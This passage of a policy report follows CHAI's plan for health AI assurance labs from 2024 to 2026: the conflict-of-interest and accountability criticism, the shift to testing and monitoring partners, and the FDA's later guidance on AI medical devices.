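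Anderson had a better argument about cost. He expected an evaluation to cost thousands of dollars, not millions, and argued that testing on old records would be cheaper than running clinical trials at many hospitals. Shamim Nemati, a professor at the University of California San Diego, preferred such trials, under government regulation. They would have dealt with much of the conflict of interest, but few startups could have afforded them.

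A cheap test might even have helped newcomers if hospitals widely accepted it. A startup that now has to prove itself separately to 20 hospitals could have shown all of them the same report. But CHAI said the labs would complement local validation, not replace it, so a startup would probably still have faced some testing at each site, with the report card as an added cost.

Nobody had settled who would pay that bill. The members who met in October 2024 asked who the labs' main customers would be, who would pay for validation, and how hospitals with few resources would get access to the results. CHAI had named vendors, health systems and insurers as intended users without choosing among them. Halamka had promised dues on a sliding scale to make access to the labs fair. But the March 2024 announcement listed access to the lab guide and registry among the benefits of paying dues, which seems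 inconsistent with a registry open to everyone.

Some startups later paid CHAI a share of their revenue instead of a membership fee, one of them told Fierce Healthcare. The terms are not public, and the deals may date from after CHAI gave up on the labs. If the deals had overlapped with the labs, CHAI would have earned more when those startups sold more, while also certifying the labs that tested their products.

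The critics' prediction that the labs would shut out startups is much less certain than the conflict of interest. The outcome depended on prices, hospitals' buying habits and rules that CHAI had yet to write, and CHAI's plan wasn't detailed enough to prove the critics wrong.

### Public authority in private hands

The remaining complaint was that CHAI lacked the FDA's public accountability, which would be a problem even if every lab were honest and cheap. The FDA answers to Congress, companies can challenge its decisions in court, and it normally has to publish proposed rules and take comments on them. CHAI had none of these obligations. Federal officials sat on its board and the FDA commissioner spoke at its launch, so hospitals could easily have mistaken its standards for the government's. Grogan and Lopez warned against steps that would "cede authority and control to would-be competitors".

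CHAI and the FDA replied that there was no authority to cede. Tazbaz and Tripathi had been non-voting members, and Pencina said that they had obtained the proper federal sign-offs to serve and that CHAI had "no interest in pushing a certain regulation". Shuren had told Congress that CHAI did not help review applications. The proposal would not have let labs approve devices.

This was legally correct, but the officials' lack of a vote is a weaker defense than it seems. Although it kept them from binding the government to CHAI's decisions, it also meant that the public's representatives had lent their names to a group they did not control and could not stop from making a bad decision.

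CHAI was not especially open, either. After a proposal to make its meetings public, one working group chose to publish summaries that did not attribute comments to speakers, and to invite public feedback. CHAI said in its newsletter that this balanced transparency with a productive working space. This is normal for a trade group, but the FDA's advisory committees generally have to meet in public.

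Private bodies carry out public work elsewhere in American health care. In Senate testimony, Mello (2024), a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, gave the example of the Joint Commission, an independent nonprofit that inspects hospitals to certify that they meet Medicare's conditions. She thought a similar certification could cover hospitals' use of AI, and that the labs and CHAI could be "pivotal supports" for it. But federal law allows Medicare to accept the Joint Commission's inspections, and Medicare can withdraw its recognition. No such law applied to the assurance labs, and the FDA had no authority over them.

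In May 2024, Shuren asked a subcommittee that Guthrie chaired for help with third-party certification. Congress could have passed a statute that set conflict-of-interest rules for the labs and gave the FDA power to inspect and remove them. That would have largely answered the lawmakers' complaint about accountability. It would also have made the labs more official and their reports harder for a startup to do without, which may be one reason members who worried about market entry asked HHS to drop the model instead.

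### The January 2025 plan

Despite the objections, HHS cited the *JAMA* proposal for a network of labs in its *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health, Human Services* (2025), published days before Trump took office. The department wrote that it expected to need "a public/private approach to quality assurance" because there would be so many different AI applications to evaluate and because local conditions mattered.

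The plan also went further than Tazbaz or Califf had in public. HHS said it might consider whether new rules were appropriate in some areas, for example to motivate "nationwide public-private approaches to validate AI" in both the delivery and the financing of care. The wording was very tentative and did not commit the next administration to anything. Still, rulemaking would have brought public notice, comments and a legal basis that critics could challenge in court, all of which the labs had lacked. It could also have made a voluntary report card a practical necessity for hospitals and developers, which startups had feared since March.

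## The end of the labs and what replaced them, 2025 and 2026

Tazbaz left the FDA on January 31, 2025, eleven days into Trump's second term, and returned to Oracle as a senior vice president for corporate strategy and operations. He seems not to have discussed assurance labs in public since then. Fierce Biotech's *FDA digital director Troy Tazbaz departs the agency* quotes his farewell post on LinkedIn, in which he thanked industry for its partnership and said the challenges ahead would need "a dynamic exchange of ideas between the public and private sectors", but the quoted passages don't mention the labs. In a later podcast, UCSF Rosenman Institute's *Making Healthcare Human Again, with Troy Tazbaz*, he talked about his wife's cancer treatment, his work at the FDA and cycling across America. The published summary doesn't mention the labs either.

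His old unit has had a lot of turnover. Sonja Fulmer was acting director until she left for the Mayo Clinic that summer. Jessica Paulsen led the unit next, and Aguilar (2025) reported in December that she was leaving too. By August 2026 the director was Rick Abramson. Tripathi also left government with the change of administration, so neither of the officials who had sat on CHAI's board was still in government to argue for the labs.

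### Why CHAI dropped the plan

Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the lab plan collapsed over a series of conversations near the start of Trump's second term. He recalled talking in early 2025 to a hospital he described as among the best resourced in the country. It was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of AI models and could not afford to do the same for many more. Anderson concluded that CHAI had wrongly expected doctors and nurses to care most about testing before a purchase, when they cared more about monitoring afterward.

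This is plausible, and it fits Califf's view that what happens after a product reaches the market matters most. But the hospital's bill doesn't weaken the case for testing before purchase. If a rich hospital struggles to oversee a few models, a small one, the kind the labs had promised to help, is even less able to find out for itself whether a product works. The *JAMA* proposal had also made monitoring one of the labs' five levels of evaluation, so CHAI could have kept the labs and changed their priorities.

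Anderson did not blame politics. He said that CHAI met Trump's transition team days after the election and then several HHS agencies, all at the administration's request. But the labs had lost their federal sponsors by February 2025. That probably mattered too, because without those sponsors a hospital had less reason to treat a lab's report as more than a private opinion. An executive who had worked closely with CHAI, speaking anonymously, gave Fierce Healthcare another explanation, that CHAI had rushed to define deliverables before its members agreed on a goal.

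CHAI did not announce the change until June 2025. On June 3, Anderson was still telling members at Stanford that "the assurance labs are not dead", in response to a newsletter from the health news site STAT that had reported they were. He told Fierce Healthcare that the change was one of "naming conventions". In early 2026, he called the lab concept a misstep.

### How the BeeKeeperAI test works

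In late May 2025, CHAI certified its first partnership for testing models, which closely resembled a testing lab. BeeKeeperAI, a software company, supplied the platform. The Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and the Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta supplied records of patients with chronic heart failure. Morehouse's patients are diverse in race, ethnicity and income, and the school wanted to study how socioeconomic conditions affect the disease.

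Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* describes a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. A company with a heart failure model says which data the model needs. These might be fields from the electronic record, clinicians' notes, scans or genomic data.
2. The two schools select those items from a master data set that they have already prepared, with patients' identities removed.
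3. The model runs on the records inside EscrowAI, BeeKeeperAI's secure platform, which protects both the patient data and the company's proprietary model.
4. The company gets its results and decides whether to publish them in CHAI's registry, and when.

Michael Blum, BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, said a simple model could finish in a week or two and would not cost much. The price rises with the amount of data, the length of access the company needs and the complexity of the model. A product that reads scans as well as records, for example, may need specialized processors.

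The platform reasonably addressed one worry from 2024, that a lab would see a competitor's product up close. CHAI also now required conflict-of-interest disclosures and agreements for certification, which its earlier outline had not spelled out. The partnership had an obvious conflict to disclose, since Mount Sinai had invested in BeeKeeperAI and stood to gain if it attracted customers.

The scheme was much weaker on publishing results than the original plan for a public registry. If developers can withhold bad results, the registry will mostly contain good ones, and a hospital that finds no entry can't tell whether the model failed or was never tested.

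The partnership couldn't provide local validation either. A good score from BeeKeeperAI would show that a model worked on past patients in New York and Atlanta, but a hospital in Idaho would still have to test it on its own records and with its own staff. Fierce Healthcare called the data nationally representative, but it came from only two medical schools. Anderson himself said CHAI's pipeline of future partners had nobody from the Mountain West, the Pacific Northwest or the Southwest.

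At launch, no developer was testing a model or waiting to test one. Blum said that many startups claim to have a finished product when they don't, and that for those already selling one, another validation "could create waves". In other words, an independent test is a risk for a company with paying customers. That is a serious problem for any voluntary scheme, and the 2024 argument over who would control the labs had mostly overlooked it.

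The certification also complicates Anderson's account that the plan collapsed around the start of 2025. That May, CHAI still wanted testing partnerships with roughly 30 health systems and expected to certify more soon. CHAI may have given up on the labs in stages, or Anderson may have simplified the timeline afterward.

### Assurance resource providers

In early June 2025, CHAI named four more companies as partners: Signal1, LensAI (now Complira), ALIGNMT AI and Ferrum. It called them assurance resource providers, the term it also used for BeeKeeperAI. Their work was quite different from BeeKeeperAI's, as the four sell hospitals software and services for managing the AI they already use.

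Signal1, for example, makes software that Mara Lederman, its co-founder and chief operating officer, calls an "AI management system". She told Fierce Healthcare that hospitals had added tools quickly without being able to see whether they were safe or worth the money. She said processes built for a pilot would not work as a hospital went from 50 tools to 100 and then 300. The software can produce reports on each tool, including CHAI's model card, a standard summary of a model. In return for CHAI's endorsement, the partners agreed to its standards and built its materials into their platforms.

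This addressed the need that Anderson said hospitals had described. It also avoided the worst conflict in the lab plan, because a company that helps a hospital monitor its own tools isn't publishing an evaluation of a competitor. But it is much less useful to a hospital deciding what to buy, because one customer's monitoring reports don't give other hospitals a common score to compare. A hospital also needs money to hire the company.

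Some startups pay CHAI a share of their revenue. If any of them are also partners, CHAI earns more when its members follow its recommendations.

Anderson also said that the partners were largely the same companies that had wanted to join the lab network. He had counted at least 32 such companies. The companies' accounts don't support this very well. Signal1 said its formal relationship with CHAI began in February 2025, although the two had probably been in contact earlier, and Lederman knew little about the labs. Complira and ALIGNMT said they became members that spring.

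On February 11, 2026, a Signal1 representative told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI was already rebranding the program and had asked companies to immediately stop describing themselves as certified by CHAI. Two years earlier, CHAI had planned to certify independent testers. Anderson called the rebranded version "a broader Partner Program". Its members by then included the technology companies ModelOp, Parachute and Citadel AI and the advisory firm EisnerAmper.

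### The op-ed by O'Neill and Makary

Between the launch of the provider program and its rebrand, the Trump administration turned against CHAI. In October 2025, Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, published an op-ed in the Washington Examiner, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They compared CHAI's role to putting Boeing in charge of airline safety. They wrote that large technology companies and hospital systems had built and funded CHAI, "perhaps looking to undercut their new competitors", and that Biden's HHS had given it "the power to regulate and stifle health-tech startups". They called this "regulatory outsourcing" and thought it was unsafe as well as unfair, because the companies that profit from AI would oversee it.

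O'Neill and Makary also objected that CHAI had Biden appointees on its board while HHS was planning third-party audits of AI developers, with CHAI "a top candidate" to carry them out. They promised that HHS would not let any private group act as "an implicitly government-backed regulator", and would not make taxpayers fund assurance labs or any other regulatory model that the department could not hold accountable. They welcomed outside advice on best practices and said CHAI should stick to advising and educating. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, reposted the piece and called CHAI a "cartel".

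The central claim, that HHS had given CHAI power to regulate, is wrong. No law passed by Congress or rule issued by HHS gave CHAI any authority. The labs could not have approved or blocked a device, and no startup needed CHAI's permission to sell a product. An article on the Pink Sheet's interview with Tazbaz described the labs as not yet part of the official regulatory process. CHAI certified no testing partners while Biden was president, and it certified BeeKeeperAI four months into Trump's term.

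The complaint about CHAI's board is partly right. Tazbaz and Tripathi sat on it while the FDA was considering a lab network, as Califf said publicly in March 2024. But they had no votes, and they had left by the time Palm announced a national network that September. O'Neill and Makary cited no document that named CHAI as a candidate for audits. Their suspicion had some basis, since HHS's January 2025 plan cited the *JAMA* proposal, but in the plan the department said only that it might consider rules. As for taxpayers, critics in 2024 had objected to labs that charged fees, and CHAI had named vendors, hospitals and insurers as possible users.

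O'Neill and Makary had better evidence for the phrase "implicitly government-backed". Federal officials had publicly associated themselves with CHAI, and Tazbaz had admitted that the FDA had no authority over the labs. This would have supported a narrower argument, that the government should not endorse testers it can't discipline. CHAI had also already abandoned the plan they were attacking, so the op-ed can't have ended the labs.

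Anderson said he had not expected it. In a letter to members he wrote that CHAI was "eager to learn more about the concerns from HHS", and he later told Fierce Healthcare that people had mistaken CHAI's interest in transparency for an attempt to be a gatekeeper or "quasi-regulatory entity". He had some reason to be surprised, since he had attended the White House launch of the AI Action Plan in July.

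CHAI then lost two founding members, Microsoft and Amazon, and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz left the board. Anderson said no health care provider had left, and that the University of Texas, Emory and others had joined since. The departures made CHAI look less like the front for big technology companies that its critics had described.

O'Neill and Makary, who wrote the op-ed, have both since left their posts. News of O'Neill's departure from HHS came in February 2026. Makary resigned as FDA commissioner in May after 13 months, according to IntuitionLabs. Kyle Diamantas, previously the deputy commissioner for foods, became acting commissioner. RAPS (2026) reported that the acting head of the FDA's drug center was pushed out after Makary left.

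### FDA policy after Tazbaz

The main policy Tazbaz left behind was a 67-page draft guidance, published by the FDA on January 6, 2025, on what makers of AI devices should show the agency and how they should manage a product over its whole life. It covers user interfaces, risks and data, and gives examples of the documents to submit (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, makers are mainly expected to explain the model's design, validate it on representative populations, address bias early and monitor for drift after sale.

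The draft puts these duties on the manufacturer, so it does not depend on labs. It also applies only to software that counts as a device.

Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI that same month and told agencies to roll back policies that followed from it, but the FDA kept the draft guidance. For fiscal year 2026, the agency put the final version on its "B-list", which *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* defines as documents the FDA will publish if resources permit. On October 1, 2026, the agency moved the guidance up to its top priorities for fiscal 2027, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. If the FDA keeps to that schedule, the final guidance will appear by the end of September 2027, up to 33 months after the draft.

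In September 2025 the FDA also asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including how to detect drift. The request set no requirements. On August 18, 2026, Abramson's unit released a discussion paper on generative AI devices that raised monitoring again (announced in FDA, 2026), so the agency evidently still had questions.

The new paper is neither draft nor final guidance. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions in it, on subjects that include risk, monitoring after sale, AI agents and a "competency-based approach" to review before sale. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before sale and to rely more on monitoring afterward.

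That trade would make sense only if the monitoring worked, and Califf had said in 2024 that health systems couldn't follow patients after they went home. A company could sell a generative product on weaker evidence, and the hospitals using it might lack the outcome data to notice that it was harming patients.

The FDA has also reopened the question that got CHAI into trouble by asking in the paper what part "independent third-party evaluators" should play in evaluation, alongside manufacturers, clinicians and health care institutions, as Digital Health Insights reported. The agency also asks about using AI agents as evaluators. By early November it had received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The FDA plans to write draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal 2027.

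### Who tests health AI now

The closest thing to an assurance lab is the AI Assessment Lab, a project of the American Heart Association and the company Dandelion Health. It is to validate predictive models for cardiovascular and related diseases. Fierce Healthcare judged it similar to CHAI's concept but smaller and better defined. The narrow scope helps because testers can agree more easily on what counts as a correct prediction of a heart attack than on a standard for all of medicine. The association also doesn't run hospitals, so it avoids one of the conflicts of interest that a university lab would have had.

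URAC, a health care accreditor, and the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, announced AI certification programs in the second half of 2025. The programs let developers and health care providers align their practices with technical and ethical standards. Certification is useful, but it can't replace testing the model, because a developer can follow good procedures and still produce a model that misses too many sick patients.

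The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which is part of HHS, has proposed an "AI Assurance Lab" of its own. NIH ran pilots with MITRE, Anderson's former employer, and found that researchers were relying on custom tools and fragmented workflows because they lacked standard methods (NIH, 2026). The proposed lab would work with biomedical researchers on real projects and turn the results into playbooks, benchmarks and testing methods. The proposal doesn't include certifying commercial products for hospitals. The lab's name is striking because O'Neill and Makary had disowned assurance labs five months earlier. But NIH would oversee this one, so it wouldn't necessarily break their promise about labs that HHS can't hold accountable.

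CHAI itself has moved further into giving advice. In July 2026 it launched PULSE, a program to help public health agencies try generative AI on five tasks, such as translation and predicting waves of drug use. PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026) reported that the consulting firm Accenture would help write the playbooks and that OpenAI and Anthropic had donated licenses for up to 2,000 users. This is awkward for a group with CHAI's history, because agencies will learn to evaluate generative AI on products donated by two of its leading developers. In August CHAI added a work group on cybersecurity risks from the most advanced models, according to Hughes's *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* (2026).

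States have also begun to test health AI through sandboxes, which are supervised programs for trying out new products, often under relaxed rules. In December 2026, Anderson discussed them with Hughes (2026) in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* and said the industry's biggest obstacle was a lack of proof that the tools work, not policy.

Meanwhile, most of the testing falls to hospitals, and many are poorly equipped for it. In August, *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026) covered a survey which found that 93% of health systems deploy AI but fewer than half have a dedicated data environment for testing it.

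Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed that Congress create a separate legal framework for AI models that academic medical centers build and use themselves. He thinks the government should regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes his opinion piece and reports that the three experts RAPS consulted supported the idea. The framework would cover many of the institutions that CHAI had hoped would host its labs, but as developers of AI rather than as testers of other developers' models.
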